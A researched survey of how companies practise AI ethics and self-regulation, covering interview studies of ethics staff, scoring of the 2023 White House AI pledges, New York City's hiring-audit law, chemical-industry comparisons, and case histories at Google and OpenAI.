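Engineers who find a biased model in an experiment don't face a launch deadline or pressure from a manager. To learn what happens when an ethics review competes with a deadline, researchers have interviewed the people who do this work and, less often, watched them do it. Most of the people they spoke to had been asked to care about ethics but not given the power to delay a product.

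### Who agreed to talk

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at established technology companies with more than 1,000 employees and offices in California. Most were responsible for ethics as part of their job, and the industry calls such people "ethics owners". The researchers also drew on their fieldwork, which included meetings of ethics owners. They do not say in their methods section how they recruited the 17 interviewees.

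Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States, for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. They used snowball sampling, in which participants suggest other participants, and included only people whose work directly affected AI products. Eleven of the 26 did this work in addition to their official jobs.

For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues recruited 48 practitioners at 12 technology companies through social media, mailing lists and personal contacts. They interviewed some and ran workshops with others to design a fairness checklist. More than half were product managers, data scientists or machine learning engineers, so this group was less specialised than the other two.

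For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and obtained 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who worked on AI ethics. Many of the others declined because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or company lawyers had advised them not to take part.

People who volunteer for such interviews probably care more about ethics than their colleagues do, and may be more frustrated. Snowball sampling can make this bias worse, since people tend to recommend others who share their views. But the refusals Ali and colleagues met suggest that some of the worst stories are missing too. None of the four studies measured whether anyone's work had prevented harm.

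### Authority to stop a release

The ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study could give advice but usually could not require anyone to follow it. Product teams were mostly friendly, but product managers controlled the time and money. If a model needed new training data, the ethics staff often had to persuade the product team to pay for it from its own budget. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it interfered with a launch.

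Ali and colleagues call these employees "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support one colleague at a time. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. This sometimes worked, but whether anyone fixed a problem depended on who was on the team. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships ethics staff relied on; an intern at one large company had three bosses in three months.

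Some managers saw no need for the ethics staff. A director at a large technology company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed and such problems rarely surfaced. Academics had repeatedly criticised that company's algorithms for racial bias. Ali and colleagues also asked product managers they knew at large companies whether their employer had a responsible AI team. Only one of the six who replied had heard of such a team.

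Metcalf and colleagues trace this weakness to three beliefs common in Silicon Valley: that technology can solve social problems, that the most talented people build it, and that the market rewards the best solutions. A company that holds these beliefs will tend to give its engineers a checklist and trust their judgement. Such a company will find it harder to accept that an outsider might be right about a product, or that a profitable product should be given up. Metcalf and colleagues warn that "doing ethics" may then become "a performance of procedure".

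Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop during a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed how an imaginary AI company could do better. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to be able to veto an AI system, with no one able to overrule them. The participants were already interested in the subject, and their proposal would give a single employee a great deal of power.

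Companies have given reviewers the power to block releases in other areas. One of Madaio and colleagues' participants recalled that product teams used to release software despite accessibility problems for disabled people, but that these problems now "definitely block shipping" until someone fixes them. Another wanted an equivalent of the "big red button" associated with software security, so that anyone could stop a launch without being labelled a troublemaker.

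It is hard to know how often ethics reviews already stop products. Metcalf and colleagues observe that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. Companies therefore learn mainly from one another's scandals, and researchers hear more about reviews that failed than about those that worked.

### When the review happens

Reviewers can achieve more when teams involve them early. Ali and colleagues' participants had good experiences when a team consulted them while it was still deciding what to build. But teams often came to them after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when any serious change would delay the launch. A reviewer at the imagined lender who objects during planning to using an applicant's college can have it left out of the model. If the reviewer raises the objection a week before launch, the team would have to retrain and retest the model, so the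 manager has a strong reason to look for a "justifiable factor" instead.

A few participants worked at companies that required impact assessments at the start of development and had a committee to approve sensitive uses. They generally liked the arrangement. Most participants described nothing so formal, and some pointed out that their companies already had formal checks for privacy and security.

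Fairness work often began by accident among the participants in Madaio and colleagues' study. One said an engineer would occasionally notice a problem and discuss it with colleagues, who then looked for a solution. Participants thought a checklist would make such work routine and give people a reason to raise concerns. They wanted to use it at points where their teams already paused, so Madaio and colleagues organized the checklist by stage of development, from first idea to monitoring after release.

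Participants also worried that teams would tick the boxes without thinking. They expected people to find ways round any fixed target, so teams using the checklist define their own criteria for fairness. This leaves no fixed target to get round, but it also lets a team choose criteria it already meets.

Madaio and colleagues did not test whether the checklist changed any products, but they looked to other professions for evidence of what might happen. Airline pilots skipped pre-flight checklist items that they thought repeated other checks, and missed critical steps. Results were more encouraging in surgery, where checklists made nurses feel freer to raise safety concerns and surgeons more likely to listen. In both professions, the effect depended heavily on how the organisation used the list.

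### What gets measured

Most of Rakova and colleagues' participants said their companies judged them on work that brought in revenue. Product teams tracked clicks, new users and time spent on a product, and making a model treat people more fairly would not improve any of these. Employees who volunteered for fairness work did not know how to describe it in their performance reviews, so they were in effect risking promotion to improve the company's products.

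The lack of a measure also affected arguments about particular products. One of Ali and colleagues' participants had worked at a company that made money by keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that it would lose more money by leaving harmful activity unchecked than by slowing it down. He never found evidence strong enough to persuade anyone, partly because the company's data systems were not designed to produce it. The burden of proof was on the person who wanted to slow the product down, so uncertainty made it easier to carry on unchanged.

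When one ethics worker recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether the target was 80% or 85%, and there was often no agreed answer. A manager in Madaio and colleagues' study suggested giving product managers a red, yellow or green rating for fairness every quarter. That would get their attention, but it would also give them a reason to make the rating look good. For example, if a lender paid bonuses for keeping the gap in approval rates between groups below 5 percentage points, staff might make the model fairer, or they might meet the target by changing which applicants they counted.

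Without such measures, staff often appealed to the company's fear of bad publicity. Rakova and colleagues heard that people would ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, which investigated COMPAS, found out about a problem. An ethics owner told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. The appeal to bad publicity is useful when a harm is likely to become public, but much weaker when the victims are, for example, loan applicants who will never learn why the lender refused them.

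### Who carries the risk

Dave, a participant in Ali and colleagues' study, had started the AI ethics work at his company. He left after realising that if a serious problem appeared near a launch, he would have to be the whistleblower, with nothing to protect him. Many participants said the pressure was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, who were often the most committed to the work and had experienced discrimination themselves.

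Madaio and colleagues' participants also feared for their careers. One described a panel at which senior employees told junior designers to do the ethical thing without worrying about the consequences. That advice is easier to follow in a senior job. Some of Rakova and colleagues' participants described stress, and some had left their organisations by the time the researchers submitted their paper about a year later, though the researchers do not say why.

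These accounts do not establish how often companies punish objectors. To find that out, researchers would need to compare the careers of people who raised concerns with those of similar colleagues who did not. But fear can weaken a review even if retaliation is rare, because a reviewer may keep quiet about a problem and the company will then record the review as successful.

The same fear can affect outside reviewers' work. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that employees may withhold information for fear of breaching confidentiality agreements, exposing the company to legal claims, or losing rewards that everyone shares if a model is released. It recommends strong protection for whistleblowers. The paper does not test whether employees withhold information for these reasons, but the concern is plausible given how many people refused to speak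 to Ali and colleagues, even anonymously.

### An ethics audit at AstraZeneca

The pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca published principles for data and AI in November 2020, then wrote detailed guidance, set up a board to review high-risk uses and hired an outside firm to audit its progress. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the process for 12 months. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people, using snowball sampling but trying to cover a range of roles and backgrounds.

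The auditors examined how the company governed AI overall and looked closely at selected projects. They asked open questions about how and why teams had built their systems, and one auditor said the most useful information came from follow-up questions. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one person. About four full-time staff had also spent 2020 and 2021 putting the principles into practice.

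The approaching audit led managers to discuss the principles with their teams and gave each part of the company a reason to develop procedures it could show the auditors. One employee said that working with the ethics team had raised new points to consider when developing an AI system. This is better evidence of changed behaviour than a published code, and it suggests that a fixed date and an outside examiner can get managers' attention. But some employees complained that preparing for the audit had become a goal in itself. Even during the audit, people in parts of the company had not heard of the document that explained how to apply the principles.

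The auditors did not review code or datasets, or test any model's outputs. One employee wondered what an audit of assumptions and paperwork had to do with AI. The auditors also had no complete list of AstraZeneca's AI systems, because the company had found it hard to agree on what counted as AI, so they relied on the business to identify projects to examine. When they asked about the training data for a system that involved an outside partner, an employee replied that the company had tried to get the data and failed.

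An audit of this kind, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, could not show that the imagined lender's model treats women fairly. The lender could also steer the auditors towards its best-run projects. Mökander and Floridi defend process audits because such audits require less access to confidential material and can improve systems a company has not yet built. They accept that these audits cannot verify the effects of AI systems that keep learning and changing.

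Their own study has similar limits. They set out to describe the difficulties of auditing and did not measure its effect on any AI system. AstraZeneca gave them access and funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, and they disclose that this could have created pressure to report good news. The later *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024) extends the observations to two years, but several of its authors were AstraZeneca employees who had helped run the programme.

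Companies can also ignore what auditors tell them. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of algorithm auditors by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, in which 80% said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. The figure does not measure what share of recommendations companies ignored.

### More staff, familiar priorities

Many of these interviews took place before 2021, and companies have since hired more people to work on responsible AI. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of practitioners, published up to August 2025, in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. Studies since 2023 describe more specialist jobs, established procedures for testing fairness, and internal rules that staff must follow. Some companies now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a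 later study by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, examines how data scientists and product managers adapt fairness checklists to their own work.

The best evidence of change comes from interviewing the same people more than once. Deng and colleagues report that Vaast (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and that they saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Most other comparisons over time involve different people at different companies, so some of the apparent progress could come from researchers finding better-informed participants.

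Companies' priorities seem to have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. In research by Smith and colleagues (2025), specialists had built dedicated systems for testing fairness but said unreasonable time limits hindered their work. Practitioners in several studies feared their reviews were becoming box-ticking exercises because they lacked the staff and time to do them properly.

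The figure of 120 is the number of papers, not companies, and it includes early studies as well as recent ones. Everyone who wrote the review had also written studies of the kind it covered, and most worked at Microsoft. Still, the complaint appears across many employers and years, so it is unlikely to come only from a few disappointed people.

The reviewed studies suggest that law can change these priorities. In four surveys that asked practitioners to compare ethical concerns, privacy consistently came first, which Deng and colleagues link to existing privacy laws. Staff also use the prospect of regulation to win money and support from managers. But legal pressure does not guarantee good work. Studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare found that companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the expertise or support to do it.

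Few researchers have directly observed how companies practice AI ethics. Interviews were the main method in the collection, with an average of 27 participants. Only three studies made structured observations of people at their ordinary work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Only nine studies included participants from Asia. Even if a company's review prevented a great deal of harm, interviews alone would seldom prove it.

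### Explanations at work

Explaining models has also become a more regular part of the job. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners mostly improvised before 2022. In a 2025 study by Habiba and colleagues, German practitioners described formal requirements from regulators, clients and their own companies' policies. Some now adapt the attribution methods SHAP and LIME to show the details that matter most to a particular audience.

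Gutierrez Lopez and Halford (2025) found that explainability work gained support inside companies once managers saw that customers wanted it. But a bank that buys a credit model may want explanations that satisfy its regulator, and these may not help a refused applicant appeal.

Practitioners do not always understand the explanations that AI tools give them. Kaur and colleagues (2020) saw data scientists trust charts from explanation tools without fully understanding them, and then invent reasons for the model's suspicious behaviour. Deng and colleagues report similar mistakes in studies from 2023 to 2025. Explanation tools could therefore help engineers explain away faults that the tools should have revealed.

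Explanations also have to pass between departments. Many data scientists are not trained to present SHAP or LIME results to managers and compliance staff, and compliance staff often struggle to turn policies into instructions that engineers can use. At the lender, a data scientist might know that an input's share depends on the comparison group but leave this out of the summary for the complaints team. An officer could then tell the applicant, in good faith, that she was refused only because of her debt.

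## Measured compliance: pledges, audit laws and other industries

Other researchers have tried to count how many companies keep a set of unenforced AI pledges or comply with a New York City law that carries fines. Research on industrial pollution goes back further and can draw on records of what factories released as well as what their owners said. AI researchers mostly lack records like these.

### The 2023 White House pledges

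Seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the US government in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists the commitments. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, share information about risks, guard unreleased models against theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, report what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change. They intended the commitments to last until regulations covered the same issues.

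Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. For example, they split the promise to guard models into three indicators: whether a company secures its model weights, has a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limits access to staff who need it. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

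A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off date. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. Each scored at least 60%, and they averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

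The September signatories had more than 15 months to publish something, yet they averaged 45%, while the July signatories averaged 69%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of a high score reflects what a company would have done without a pledge.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and none met all three indicators. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that cannot be right, because the other five companies scored at most two points each, which puts the average at no more than 21%.

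Some high scores mean less than they seem to. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, but many of them make no models that produce either. Every company described its models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. That fits the interviews in which ethics staff said they could advise a product team but not stop it.

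### What a missing disclosure proves

A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have fulfilled the other seven without disclosing it. It might say little about how it protects its weights because the details would help a thief, or it might have no right to reveal what it discussed with a government or another company. The 11 zeros for weight security therefore do not show that 11 companies left their weights unprotected. Some signatories hardly develop models, so the commitment to secure weights made little sense for them.

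The need for secrecy does not explain all the low scores, however. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to meet two of the three indicators on model weights, so other companies could probably disclose more without helping anyone steal theirs. Rewards for reporting flaws work only if outsiders know about them, yet eight companies scored zero on the commitment to offer them.

A point does not prove good conduct either, because the researchers relied on the companies' own accounts and gave credit for any constructive step. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

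Wang and colleagues regard the lack of verification as a flaw in the pledge itself. The White House did not say what would count as keeping a commitment or create a way to monitor the companies. One aim was to earn the public's trust, but the public could not tell which companies had kept their word. The companies were left to judge their own compliance. Salesforce counted its scheme for rewarding people who find security flaws as fulfilling the pledge, without saying that it covered its AI systems. Meta counted publishing material about its models as sharing information, which the researchers thought required more than public disclosure.

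They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would suffice, fit each company's role in the industry, and require regular public reports. Anthropic already had a web page matching each of its commitments to actions it had taken. Such pages would make claims easier to check, but someone with access to the company would still have to check them. The same is true of later promises, including a further White House pledge in September 2026.

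Even complete disclosure would not show that the pledge had changed the companies' behavior. To show this, researchers would need to know what the companies were doing before July 2023, or compare them with similar companies that did not sign.

### Later scorecards

Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about a model's data, computing power, risks and use. In the index's 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The index's researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the fall does not measure how much any one developer changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, who had led on the White House pledges, scored in the middle.

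IBM had met only about half of the White House indicators. A company can therefore rank high or low depending on which promises someone counts, and it can truthfully advertise whichever result suits it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on safety more broadly. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including xAI and Meta, received grades in the D range. Experts can judge the quality of a safety plan, which a yes-or-no indicator cannot capture, but their grades depend more on their own views about the risks. The experts also rely largely on what companies choose to reveal.

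### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to certain automated tools that screen job applicants or candidates for promotion in the city. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify the candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

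The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a hiring practice may be discriminatory. A ratio of 0.75 would therefore call for a closer look, though it would not prove that the employer had broken the law.

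Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.4, and keep using the tool without violating it, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The city expected publicity to reduce bias because applicants could avoid employers with biased tools, and employers would look for fairer tools.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor treats everyone above the median score as selected, which can hide a large difference between groups among the top candidates. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

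### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices to applicants, as a job applicant would. The students searched in autumn 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

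It would be easy to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know this. An employer with no published audit might:

- not use an automated hiring tool;
- use one without knowing about the law;
- have decided that its tool falls outside the law;
- still be looking for an auditor or waiting for the results;
- have completed an audit and decided not to publish it;
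- have sent its notices to applicants by email or post;
- have published the documents somewhere hard to find.

Some of these employers would be breaking the law and others would not, but outsiders cannot tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied, but could not determine how many were required to.

The law's definition of a hiring tool is largely responsible. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a recruiter's. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties because one says its recruiters give equal weight to an interview, a claim applicants cannot check. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

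Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad result. A fine of $1,500 a day would total $547,500 over a year, but a federal discrimination case could cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and did not publish it. These findings are consistent with selective publication, though the researchers could not prove it.

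The sample was mostly employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs. The students also did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send to applicants later. These limits affect the counts, but a larger search would have the same problem with the definition.

The law did change some behaviour. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City in order to comply. Whether this helped applicants depends on how its recruiters make decisions, and the law does not require anyone to audit those decisions.

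### Inside the published audits

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find between July 2023 and November 2024. They had to search for the audits because the city keeps no central collection, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits.

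In 53% of those audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure is not directly comparable with nine out of 386, because one audit may contain a dozen ratios, and Gerchick and colleagues counted an audit if any of its ratios was low. Their collection was also later and much larger.

Even a good ratio may not describe what happened to the applicants. The law lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own decisions. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data. Auditors used test data in sixteen percent of the reports, and in some cases they had generated applicants' scores at random. A tool that discriminates in practice could easily pass such a test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by Cen and Alur (2024), points out that the city's rules leave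 auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Missing information was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* other applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate must lie in the range

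$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\leq\; \text{selection rate} \;\leq\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 36 of the 100 applicants known to be women. The published ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. If 25 other applicants did not state their sex, and all were women the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 36/125, or 28.8%, and the ratio would fall to 0.72. If the tool had selected all 25 of these women, the ratio would rise to 1.22.

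Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that those applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. That still leaves a lot of uncertainty, yet some vendors and auditors presented the results as showing no bias. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases".

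An employer that publishes one of these audits may have done everything the law requires. But a rejected applicant who found the audit still could not tell from it whether the tool had treated people like her fairly at that company. Similarly, she could not tell from a certificate for a lender's management system whether the lender's credit model was fair.

### How the city enforced the law

DCWP relied on complaints to find employers that broke the law. But an applicant can complain about a missing audit only if she knows that the employer used an automated tool and that the law covers it, and she would have learned both from the missing documents. In testimony on a later bill, DCWP said that it had received few complaints about Local Law 144, was taking "an education-first approach" and was not an expert in artificial intelligence.

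The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports the findings, which were published in December 2025. When auditors phoned the city's helpline with test questions about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

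DCWP had also reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP had written a workbook for such reviews but had not used it properly, and it had not consulted the city's technology office.

The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to DLA Piper, the agency promised to direct complaints to the right staff, train those staff, adopt written procedures, and interview employers or ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Demonstrations could help most, because an inspector who watches a recruiter use a tool can judge whether its score is only one factor among many.

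DCWP has since become better equipped to enforce the law. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has prioritised algorithmic decisions. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) described a city strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws.

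Employers have more reason to worry than they did in 2023, and law firms are telling their clients so. But when Gerchick and colleagues published their study in mid-2025, two years after enforcement began, they knew of no action against any employer under Local Law 144. A few public cases, especially against employers that had wrongly declared their tools outside the law, would be better evidence of a change in policy than staff and priorities are.

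### Chemical plants and air pollution

In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of an American company, Union Carbide, and the disaster badly damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code of conduct on environmental and safety practices that every member had to adopt. The code had no explicit penalties for members that ignored it.

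Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American factories above a certain size have to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the federal government, whether or not their owners belong to the association. King and Lenox could therefore compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies over time. They found no sign that the programme had made its members improve faster, and members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

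King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without sanctions, because a company can benefit from a programme's reputation while leaving the work to others. Their comparison does not prove that joining made any company worse, because members chose to belong to the association and differed from other companies in ways the researchers could not fully account for. But a trade association that claimed the programme was working would have expected the opposite result.

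In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel asked when a promise to self-regulate leads to better conduct. They studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to finding, reporting and correcting their own violations in return for lighter penalties, and the study examined whether those sites' compliance then improved.

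Sites were more likely to keep their promise if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and also if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. A manager who volunteers may believe in the promise, and regular inspections give that manager an argument for spending money on it. A manager who promises only to escape a penalty may lose interest once the threat has passed. Sites with poor records were the least likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

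Who pays the auditor also matters. Wright and colleagues cite an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) assigned auditors to a random half of the factories, paid them from a common fund and subjected their work to spot checks. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most, but it is strong evidence that the usual arrangement produced false reports.

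### How far the comparison carries

Neither the White House pledges nor Responsible Care had penalties, and a company could improve its reputation just by joining either one. Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher than other AI companies, while members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than other chemical companies. But Wang and colleagues measured what companies published, whereas King and Lenox measured pollution from factories, and a chemical company might also have scored well on its documents alone.

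AI has no equivalent of the federal record of toxic releases. Nobody collects comparable figures on how many qualified applicants each lender or employer wrongly rejects, so researchers cannot compare companies that adopt a code with companies that do not. New York City could have started such a record for hiring tools if its audit law had covered every tool that scores applicants and required employers to send their audits to one place. Even with such a record, people would find it harder to agree on how to measure fairness than on how to weigh a chemical.

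The comparison is weakest for the most dangerous capabilities of frontier models. A factory releases chemicals every year, so a regulator can see whether it is improving, but a developer with poor safeguards might go for years without a catastrophe. A good record would therefore be little evidence that the developer's safeguards work.

Short and Toffel's findings apply better to organisations that inspectors already visit. The imagined lender is in much the same position as the industrial sites they studied, because bank examiners can ask to see its records. Nobody checked whether the AI developers that signed the 2023 pledges kept them, though some states now have laws on frontier developers. The developers had volunteered without a specific threat of punishment, which Short and Toffel found to be a good sign, but they were not under close surveillance. The findings also suggest that pledges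 are least reliable from companies with poor records, which are usually the companies a government most wants to reform.

The lesson from Gujarat would be the easiest to test on AI. Under Local Law 144, employers hire their own auditors, who must be independent but may still want to be hired again. The city could assign auditors at random to half of the employers that report using a hiring tool, pay them from a common fund and recheck some of their work. If the assigned auditors found many more ratios below 0.8 than those chosen by employers, the city would know how far to trust its existing audits.

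## Case histories: company self-regulation under pressure, 2019 to 2026

Case histories can show what happens inside a company when keeping a promise starts to hurt its business, which counts of compliance cannot. Most describe failures, since journalists, employees and lawyers expose broken promises, while a company that loses a contract by keeping a promise may never mention it. The best-documented cases involve Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

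### Google's ethics council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on difficult questions such as facial recognition. The council was meant to help Google apply the AI principles it had published the year before. It could make recommendations but could not stop a product. Google chose the members and could disband the council at any time.

One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for her removal, citing her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Floridi, also a member, said publicly that inviting James had been a serious mistake. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

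The employees turned out to have more power over the council than it would have had over Google. Any politically mixed council might have caused a dispute, but Google had not explained how it chose the members and had no way to hear objections to them, so it could only ignore the petition or give in.

### Gebru and Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. They had helped design the SMACTR audit and had led the papers that proposed datasheets and model cards. In 2020 Gebru co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from their training text.

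Google required an internal review before its researchers published anything. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if they did not tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says the company fired her.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and that the researchers had submitted it a day before the deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, responded that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. Reuters reported that month that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" and had asked researchers on at least three papers not to portray its technology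 negatively.

In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company. According to news reports, she had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google then revised its rules for reviewing research.

Outsiders cannot settle every disputed fact, but the review lacked two of the conditions that Daniels and Sabin set. Gebru did not learn who had made the decision, and she could not appeal to anyone outside the chain of managers who had made it. A procedure meant to improve research had become a way to stop a paper that was awkward for the company. The researchers bound by this procedure had no way to enforce it against Google.

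### The pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google's 2018 principles listed things it would not build, including weapons and any surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms. Google wrote the list after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage.

The pledge had some effect. Google let the drone contract expire, and in October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Google also said it lacked some of the required security certifications, so it may have been unable to take on the whole contract even without the principles.

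On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it had pledged not to pursue. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that democracies should lead AI development amid global competition, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law.

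Google thus replaced a substantive promise with a procedural one. Under the old principles, anyone who learned that Google had built a weapon could have said it had broken its word, whereas now Google can build one and say that it carried out due diligence. Employees and customers could complain about the change, but no outside body had the power to reverse it.

### Safety frameworks and competitors

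Competition also led developers to change their frontier safety frameworks.

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a clause allowing it to adjust its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI explained the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape" and promised that after any adjustment it would keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported reactions from critics, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Critics also objected that OpenAI no longer required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation.

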